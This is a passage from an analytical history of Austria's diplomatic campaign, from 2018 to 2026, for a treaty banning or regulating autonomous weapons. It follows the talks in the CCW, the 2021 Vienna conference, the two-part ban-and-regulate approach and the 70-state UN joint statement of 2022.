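Delegates argued over their conclusions until after 1 a.m. on Saturday 1 September. Reaching Critical Will's list, *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, shows that Austria took the floor eight times on 30 and 31 August, while states were revising the report. *Mind the downward spiral* (Acheson 2018) recounts that the United States and Russia denied that human rights law necessarily applied to autonomous weapons, and that Austria and Costa Rica insisted on references to both ethics and human rights.

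Austria got half of what it asked for, since the agreed conclusions cite "relevant ethical perspectives" as a guide for future work but do not name human rights law. Brazil, Chile and other Latin American states refused any mention of the weapons' supposed benefits. The principles avoid the word "benefits", but one of them invites states to consider how the technology might help uphold humanitarian law, which comes close to the American argument.

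The group recommended ten more days of talks in 2019 under the existing mandate. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Majority call to negotiate a new treaty* (2018) blamed the consensus rule for this result and said that most of the 88 participating states wanted a treaty. Wareham's list from May named only 32 individually, so the majority claim seems to rest on statements by the African Group and the Non-Aligned Movement on behalf of their members. Even so, treaty supporters outnumbered the five states that refused to go beyond discussion.

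Austria could have refused to consent to another year of talks, but that might have ended the only formal process on the subject. It also accepted a principle that the CCW was an appropriate framework for the issue. The European Union's *EU Statement* (2018), made in April on behalf of all member states, likewise called the CCW the relevant forum.

### The March 2019 statement and the guiding principles

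The experts met again from 25 to 29 March 2019. In a session on military applications, Austria responded to the claim that autonomous weapons would be beneficial by saying that any military value had to be weighed against legal and ethical risks (Austria 2019). It repeated that machines should not make life-and-death decisions and agreed with Germany that the key question was how to ensure human control over critical functions.

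Much of the statement concerned data. Armies struggle to collect accurate information during fighting because conditions change constantly, communications fail and the parties withhold it. A system that learned from incomplete or biased data could misjudge its targets, and Austria warned that self-learning would multiply the effect of a wrong input. Soldiers also act on bad intelligence, so poor data alone does not show that a machine would do worse. The argument about multiplication is stronger, because an error in a shared program could recur wherever an army used it.

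Austria then turned to the "black box" problem, which arises when people cannot explain why an artificial intelligence system reached its conclusion. It called inexplicable choices of target morally unacceptable and said that people must be able to retrace and understand any choice an autonomous weapon made. Austria also said that operators should understand the target profiles, the descriptions that a weapon matches against what its sensors detect, and that weapons that changed these profiles through self-learning were unacceptable. These demands were more precise than those Austria had made in 2014 or 2015, and an engineer could test a design against them. They also complicate the American example, because a torpedo that reliably spared civilian ships might do so by methods nobody could fully explain.

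The group drew up ten possible guiding principles in August 2018 and endorsed eleven in 2019. The 2018 list required states to retain human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, and to operate the weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control". It did not require human control over target selection. In a webinar that the Austrian ministry supported, the German researcher Anja Dahlmann called the endorsement a turning point but saw little progress towards binding rules afterwards, according to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2024).

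The group worked by consensus, so Austria must at least have been willing to accept the principles, but it did not treat them as a substitute for a treaty. In September 2019 Foreign Minister Alexander Schallenberg told the UN General Assembly that machines could not be left to decide over life and death, and called for a ban. He also announced a conference on the subject in Vienna for 2021.

### Why the ministry wanted a treaty

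Austrian officials most consistently gave a moral reason. In October 2018 Hajnoczi argued that machines lack moral judgement and mercy, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *UN head calls for a ban*. But a government could oppose the weapons for this reason and still be content with a declaration, as Germany was.

Austria set out the legal case for a treaty most fully at UN consultations in New York in May 2025. Austria (2025) said that many disarmament treaties spell out how humanitarian law applies to a particular weapons technology, and that some prohibit weapons that nobody can use lawfully. It noted that the CCW follows this approach. Humanitarian law was written for people, and applying it to algorithms without further guidance would leave too much unclear.

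This argument helps reconcile the demand for a treaty with Austria's 2015 statement that meaningful human control introduced no new legal norm. If the purpose of a treaty is to spell out existing law for a new technology, Austria could consistently hold that uncontrolled weapons were already illegal and that states still needed a treaty. Austria also pointed out that governments in the Geneva talks understood control and predictability very differently, and that legal reviews of weapons are only as effective as the rules that reviewers apply. That is a good answer to states that considered national reviews sufficient.

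The comparison with earlier treaties has limits. An inspector can pick up a landmine and identify it, but Austria acknowledged in 2025 that autonomous weapons are a complex category whose development is hard to predict. A rule on human control must also cover what commanders know and do. The argument also dates from seven years after the ministry called for a ban, so it is better evidence of how the ministry later defended that choice than of its original reasons.

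Austria also had its own interest in limiting autonomous weapons, and a stronger one than most states had, because it was small and belonged to no alliance. Kmentt (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*, warned that these weapons would be cheap and spread easily, so countries that did not develop them would still face the consequences.

Parliament seems to have followed the ministry. A motion and committee debate in 2020 led to the Nationalrat's *Verbot von autonomen Waffensystemen ohne menschliche Kontrolle* (2021), a lower-house resolution asking the government to work for a ban on autonomous weapons without comprehensive human control. By then the ministry had been doing so for almost three years, and the motion recounted Austria's steps in 2018 and 2019. In 2018 the European Parliament also urged member states to seek negotiations on a treaty, with a majority of 82 per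 cent according to PAX's *Crunch Time* (2019), but only after Austria had made its demand.

Officials are a more likely source of the policy. Hajnoczi, a veteran of the landmine treaty, was still speaking for Austria on autonomous weapons in 2018. Austria called for a ban in April 2018, nine months after states adopted the nuclear ban treaty and a month before Austria ratified it on 8 May. By then, the diplomats concerned were used to working on treaties that the major powers opposed, and they had recently completed one.

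Campaigners influenced the wording of Austria's August mandate, since it combined two of their favourite phrases. There is less evidence of pressure from inside Austria. The campaign's April delegation had members from thirteen countries, but none from Austria. It is unclear whether Austrian arms manufacturers tried to influence the decision.

### Other European states with similar records

A record of banning weapons did not always lead a state to demand a treaty. Norway had launched the negotiations on cluster munitions and hosted the first conference on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons. But Wareham listed it neither among the states that wanted new law nor among those opposed, and in August it appeared to favour the Franco-German declaration. Its NATO membership might explain its caution, but Switzerland, which is neutral, took the same position.

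Human Rights Watch notes that Germany had formally supported the 2006 request for a mandate on cluster munitions, but Wareham counted it among about a dozen opponents of new law on autonomous weapons. Its government also faced more visible domestic pressure than Austria's. On the last scheduled day of the August session, the parliamentary group of the Social Democrats, a governing party, called for further steps towards a worldwide ban (Brunner and Hitschler 2018, *Autonome Waffensysteme international ächten*). The following February the group demanded a ban under international law (Hitschler, Brunner and Weber 2019, *Keine Automatisierung der Kriegsführung*), and that June the opposition Greens proposed a UN treaty (Keul, Brugger and colleagues 2019, *Für einen VN-Verbotsvertrag*). Belgium's parliament passed a resolution in July 2018 urging the government to support a prohibition, but the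 following month Acheson listed Belgium among the apparent supporters of a declaration. Parliamentary pressure was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a government to demand a treaty.

The Netherlands was on neither of Wareham's lists, and Acheson did not name it among the declaration's supporters. A treaty with a strict definition of human control could have banned weapons like the Harpy, which the Dutch considered acceptable.

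Ireland is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that Austria's past explains its call for a treaty. Like Austria, it is outside NATO. It had co-written the 2006 proposal on cluster munitions and was a lead sponsor of the 2016 nuclear resolution. Yet in August 2018 it seemed to support a declaration rather than a treaty, as did Sweden, which had also co-written the 2006 proposal. Austria had been bolder than both since 2014, when it asked states to freeze their autonomous weapons programmes. Austria and the Holy See were the only European states to have called for a treaty until Liechtenstein did so in October 2018.

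## Building a coalition of states, 2020 to 2022

### The coalition programme and the parliamentary resolution

Austria's conservative People's Party and the Greens formed a government in January 2020. The Austrian government's *Regierungsprogramm 2020* (2020) promised to keep pressing for a global ban on nuclear weapons and to continue Austria's initiatives on disarmament and arms control. Neither its foreign-policy chapter nor its defence chapter names autonomous weapons. The closest commitment was to strengthen international initiatives against the problems that artificial intelligence creates for human rights, the rule of law and democracy. The digital policy chapter, *Digitalisierung & Innovation* (2020), also promised to define red lines for the Austrian state's own use of AI. The Foreign Ministry had general backing for disarmament, but no instruction in its chapter about the autonomous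 weapons it had wanted to ban since 2018.

On 24 February 2021, the Nationalrat, the lower house of Austria's parliament, adopted a resolution asking the government to seek a ban on autonomous weapons in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) and the UN General Assembly's First Committee. Twenty months later, Austria spoke in the First Committee for 70 states. Ewa Ernst-Dziedzic of the Greens and Gudrun Kugler of the People's Party had moved the resolution, according to the Nationalrat's *Verbot des Einsatzes autonomer Waffensysteme* (2021). Its last request repeats the governing coalition's sentence on artificial intelligence almost word for word and adds a reference to peacekeeping and disarmament. The resolution also asked that the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research in the European Union, continue to exclude weapons that could choose and attack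 targets without human control. A member recalled in the Nationalrat in 2024 that the vote had been unanimous.

During the debate the Social Democrat Robert Laimer called for an Austrian law against producing such weapons or moving them through the country. Foreign Minister Alexander Schallenberg replied that the government wanted to go much further and obtain a worldwide ban, according to the transcript of the Nationalrat (2021). He named the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons as models and expected a treaty within a few years. Austria could pursue both a national law and a treaty, as it had with landmines and cluster munitions, which it outlawed at home before the treaties on them existed. By November 2021 the Austrian Red Cross had drafted a national ban on fully autonomous weapons, which the foreign and defence ministries were examining.

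### The online conference of September 2021

Schallenberg had been promising a conference since 2019. In November 2020 he told a German newspaper that he hoped the conference would start a process leading to a convention on artificial intelligence on the battlefield (Connor, 2020, *Austria wants ethical rules for killer robots*). He wanted rules in place before autonomous weapons reached the battlefield, and a movement of states, experts and organisations like the Red Cross to bring those rules about.

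The ministry moved the meeting from Vienna online and held it on the afternoons of 15 and 16 September 2021. Governments, international organisations, campaigners, academics, companies and journalists could all register, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Safeguarding Human Control over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021). Schallenberg opened it with Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, Phil Twyford, New Zealand's disarmament minister, and Gilles Carbonnier, vice president of the International Committee of the Red Cross. Three panels followed, with twelve experts on law, ethics and security. The programme of the Austrian Ministry for European and International Affairs (2021) included no government that had rejected new law, so the speakers could develop the case for a treaty but had few opponents to test it against.

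The lawyers worked on a problem that Austria had created for itself in 2015 by saying that human control was not a new legal norm. Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan, a researcher at a German security institute, agreed that humanitarian law does not explicitly mention human control, but argued that its rules on distinction, proportionality and command responsibility already imply that control is required. In her view, states still need a further framework to settle what control means in practice. Richard Moyes of Article 36 added that a treaty that only repeated existing law would be inadequate. He drew a comparison with the European Union's data protection regulation, which governments wrote because general law did not deal specifically enough with automated processing of people's data.

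Acheson and Pytlak (2021) reported in *Austria's conference on autonomous weapons offers bold support for a ban* that an audience member then asked how to define human control. Moyes thought it a mistake to settle the definition first. He wanted a group of willing states to start writing a treaty and work out the definition as they went. Austria and its partners had written the landmine treaty in much this way, but they began with an object that everyone could recognise.

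Colonel Markus Reisner of the Austrian military academy described a simulation in which a computer pilot beat a human F-16 pilot because it flew more aggressively. He concluded that designers must let people intervene at any time. Many governments would not accept that condition, because it excludes munitions that nobody can call off after launch. Discussing speed, the political scientist Frank Sauer said that people make mistakes, but they don't all make the same mistake at the same moment, as copies of one program can. He recalled that President Kennedy had stalled for time during the Cuban missile crisis while his officers urged air strikes. Austria had warned in March 2019 that self-learning could multiply a single error, and Sauer extended this concern from individual targets to accidental wars.

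Two speakers from the technology industry described opposition among the people who would build the weapons. Liz O'Sullivan, a chief executive, had left a previous employer after it joined a Pentagon project on drone imagery and refused to rule out weapons work. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, cited surveys in which 74 per cent of researchers opposed autonomous weapons and about a third would resign if forced to work on them. These figures are better evidence that a ban would have supporters in the industry than that resignations would stop the work, because survey answers are a weak guide to behaviour and a government can usually hire someone else.

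The speakers disagreed about where to negotiate. Nakamitsu urged states to redouble their efforts in the CCW, and Belgium, which chaired the expert group, called it the right forum in a video message. Twyford wanted to give the CCW every possible opportunity. Wanda Muñoz, a Latin American disarmament consultant, thought like-minded countries should start a process elsewhere if the CCW failed. In its announcement, *Safeguarding Human Control over Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), the Austrian Ministry for European and International Affairs said the meeting was meant to help the expert group reach a successful outcome before that year's review conference. Schallenberg called the meeting a first step in a longer process towards a treaty.

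### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Several speakers favoured a two-part treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross had proposed this in May 2021. It wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to require human control over the others, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). Laurent Gisel, one of the organisation's lawyers, explained in September that a weapon is too unpredictable if its users cannot understand, predict or explain its effects. For weapons that remained legal, states would limit the types of target and the length of an attack, restrict use to places without civilians, and set requirements for human supervision.

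Under such rules, an army could probably keep the artillery system that delegates discussed in 2018, whose munitions search a small area for vehicles, if it fired them only where there were no civilians. An otherwise identical munition designed to find people would be illegal, no matter how accurate it was. Carbonnier gave a moral reason for this: "Targeting humans amounts to death by algorithm."

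The approach eased the old dispute over definitions. A two-part treaty can define autonomous weapons broadly enough to include air defences, because most of the weapons it covers remain legal under conditions. The hard decisions are then about which weapons to ban and which to regulate, and governments can agree on the two-part structure long before they settle those.

Austria and like-minded states developed the approach of combining prohibitions with positive duties in joint papers to the expert group in 2021 and 2022. Belgium saw growing convergence on both parts among CCW members. As chair, it had an interest in finding convergence, but Article 36's *International law and safeguarding human control* (2021) also took the conference as a sign that states were coming together around this combination. The prohibitions Austria was proposing by 2024 were very close to those the Red Cross had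 suggested.

### The review conference of December 2021

The CCW held its sixth review conference in Geneva in December 2021. A cabinet paper from the Austrian chancellery (Bundeskanzleramt, 2021) gives the planned dates as 13 to 17 December and lists autonomous weapons among the subjects for debate. The conference did not grant the negotiating mandate that treaty supporters needed.

Any member of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) could have prevented a binding agreement there. According to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, the states that were building autonomy into their weapons, including Russia and the United States, had resisted such an agreement and argued for a less restrictive code of conduct. The code would not have bound them, but if the association is right, the two governments had softened a little since August 2018, when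 they opposed even the political declaration that France and Germany wanted.

The result cannot have surprised the ministry. Alexander Kmentt, who was again running its disarmament department, had briefed Austria's national committee on the law of war on 11 November. He complained that the Geneva talks focused too little on substance and too much on whether the process should stay in the CCW. The minutes, BMEIA's *Hybride Sitzung der Nationalen Kommission zur Umsetzung des Humanitären Völkerrechts* (2021), describe a ban there as "extremely unlikely". Eight weeks before the briefing, the ministry had publicly presented its conference as a contribution to the CCW's success.

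The two positions can be reconciled. Austria needed the support of governments such as New Zealand's, which wanted to exhaust the CCW process before trying anything else. Visible effort in Geneva would therefore have been useful even to a diplomat who expected it to fail, though the minutes do not record this as Kmentt's reason.

Kmentt also announced that the ministry planned another conference in Vienna in 2022, with like-minded states, the Red Cross and campaigners. At the time, his department was also preparing the first meeting of the nuclear ban treaty's members, to be held in Vienna, while governments were finishing a political declaration on explosive weapons in towns and cities. In October 2022, when Austria listed forthcoming conferences on autonomous weapons, it named one in the Netherlands and one in Costa Rica but none of its own.

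Austria stayed in the CCW after the review conference. The expert group continued in 2022, and members presented and discussed proposals for possible measures. Article 36 judged that the CCW had failed to make progress in 2021 or 2022. Austria and its partners were more positive, saying the discussions had brought states closer on substance even though they had not produced "further concrete outcomes".

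### Seventy states in New York

On 21 October 2022 Austria read out a statement on autonomous weapons to the First Committee in New York on behalf of 70 states, including itself. It was the largest cross-regional statement on the subject up to then, according to UNA-UK's *UK joins states at the General Assembly calling for action*. UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the United Nations, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had lobbied the British government to sign.

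Austria coordinated the text of the joint statement and looked for common ground. Article 36's *Ground-breaking UN joint statement on autonomous weapons* (2022) explains that the text avoided the two most divisive questions, whether states needed a legal instrument and whether the CCW was the only place to negotiate one. Supporters and opponents of a treaty could both sign without changing their positions.

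This worked well with Western governments. France, Britain and the United States all signed, although they had rejected negotiations on new law in April 2018. So did Australia and South Korea, which had been among the firmest opponents that August. Of NATO's 30 members at the time, 27 signed, as did every European Union member except Poland. Russia, Israel, China and India did not sign.

Other regions had far fewer signatories. The only African states to sign were the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Lesotho, Namibia and Sierra Leone. In August 2021, Human Rights Watch had counted 31 states that wanted a ban, but at least ten of them did not sign, including Cuba, Egypt and the Holy See. The most striking absence was Brazil, which had joined Austria and Chile in proposing a treaty in 2018.

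Brazil's reasons for not joining are unclear, but it may have objected to the opening paragraph. The 70 states' *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) begins by stating that new technologies "could help to better protect civilians in conflict in certain circumstances". Brazil and Chile had refused to let the experts' conclusions mention such benefits in August 2018, though Chile accepted the sentence in 2022.

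The signatories then listed humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical concerns, and saw an urgent need for "appropriate rules and measures, such as principles, good practices, limitations and constraints". A treaty could contain limitations and constraints, but so could a government's own military manual. Later in the text the signatories proposed "internationally agreed rules and limits", which is stronger because it excludes purely national measures, though they wanted such rules only "where appropriate and necessary".

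They said the Geneva talks had brought states closer together on the two-part approach. In their version, states would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law and regulate other types. They admitted that governments understood the terms for human control differently, and wrote that people must exert "appropriate control, judgement and involvement". The wording combines "control", the noun campaigners favoured, with "judgement", the one the United States used. The text does not include Austria's own phrase, "meaningful human control", or the words "treaty" or "legally binding".

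The signatories likewise praised the work of the CCW and asked the UN Secretary-General to press for an outcome in its expert group. They also urged CCW members, "together with all UN Member States", to intensify their consideration of the issue, and welcomed the Dutch and Costa Rican conferences. Supporters of the CCW could read this as support for the Geneva talks, while governments that wanted to leave the forum could cite the appeal to all UN member states.

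### Breadth against precision

Austria made its largest concession for wide support in the passage on prohibition. A ban on weapons that nobody can use lawfully adds little to existing law, because using them is already illegal. The Red Cross proposal would have banned machines that target people, even those able to tell soldiers from civilians. A government could sign the 2022 statement and continue to develop such a machine if it considered the machine lawful. The text also fell well short of the ban that the Austrian parliament had requested the year before.

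Even so, the joint statement did not bind the ministry to prefer soft measures, and Austria kept calling in its own name for a treaty. Andreas Bilgeri, a diplomat at its Geneva mission, wrote in Ethik und Militär's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) that soft law would not be enough to stop states from pushing the boundaries further. The joint statement was a minimum that many governments could accept, including several that had refused to discuss any prohibitions four years earlier.

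Article 36 thought the politics around the statement mattered more than its wording, because states had overcome some of their habits of acting in groups at the CCW. Stop Killer Robots' *70 states deliver joint statement on autonomous weapons systems* (2022) also praised states for breaking out of "fixed groups" and called the result a building block towards a treaty. Both organisations wanted a treaty, so they had reason to describe the statement favourably.

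Some of the states that signed Austria's 2022 joint statement appear to have moved towards supporting a treaty by 2024, but others did not. At the ministry's conference in April 2024, Belgium, Germany and Switzerland favoured treaty negotiations, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation*. In 2018 Belgium and Switzerland had apparently preferred a declaration, and campaigners had counted Germany among the opponents of new law. Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States had also signed, but in 2024 they still considered the CCW the most appropriate forum. Austria had won their signatures by leaving the choice of forum open.

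### What New York made possible

In Geneva, one state's objection could have kept the two-part approach out of a formal conclusion. In the First Committee, a group of states can make a joint statement without the consent of others, and a majority can pass a resolution. Austria had used a majority vote there in 2016 to open negotiations on the nuclear ban. Article 36 had the same possibility in mind when it urged states to choose in 2023 between negotiations under a UN mandate and a free-standing process.

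The move also brought in more states, since the CCW had about 125 members in 2022 and the General Assembly has 193. States outside the CCW had no vote in Geneva, and Bilgeri counted their inclusion among the main advantages of the New York process.

Russia objected to this route the following year, when Austria and its partners put forward a resolution. According to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023), the Russian delegate said that the text sought to undermine what states had created under the CCW. The complaint has some merit, since governments that expect a treaty elsewhere have less reason to compromise in Geneva. But the resolution did not end the Geneva talks, which had produced principles but no negotiating mandate in more than nine years. The General Assembly can start negotiations, but it cannot make Russia or the United States join the resulting treaty.

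### After 2022

In the First Committee, 164 states voted for the 2023 resolution and five voted against it. The General Assembly adopted it that December and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Representatives of 144 states attended the ministry's conference in Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024. In November 2026 the CCW's next review conference extended the expert work without opening treaty negotiations. On 30 November the foreign affairs committee of Austria's lower house voted unanimously for a binding ban on autonomous weapons without human control over critical functions, and for a legal framework covering other autonomous weapons (APA-OTS, *Österreich fordert Verbot autonomer Waffensysteme und Freilassung politischer Gefangener in Belarus*, 2026). The Greens wanted an Austrian law as well, but Kugler raised concerns about Austria banning the weapons on its own.
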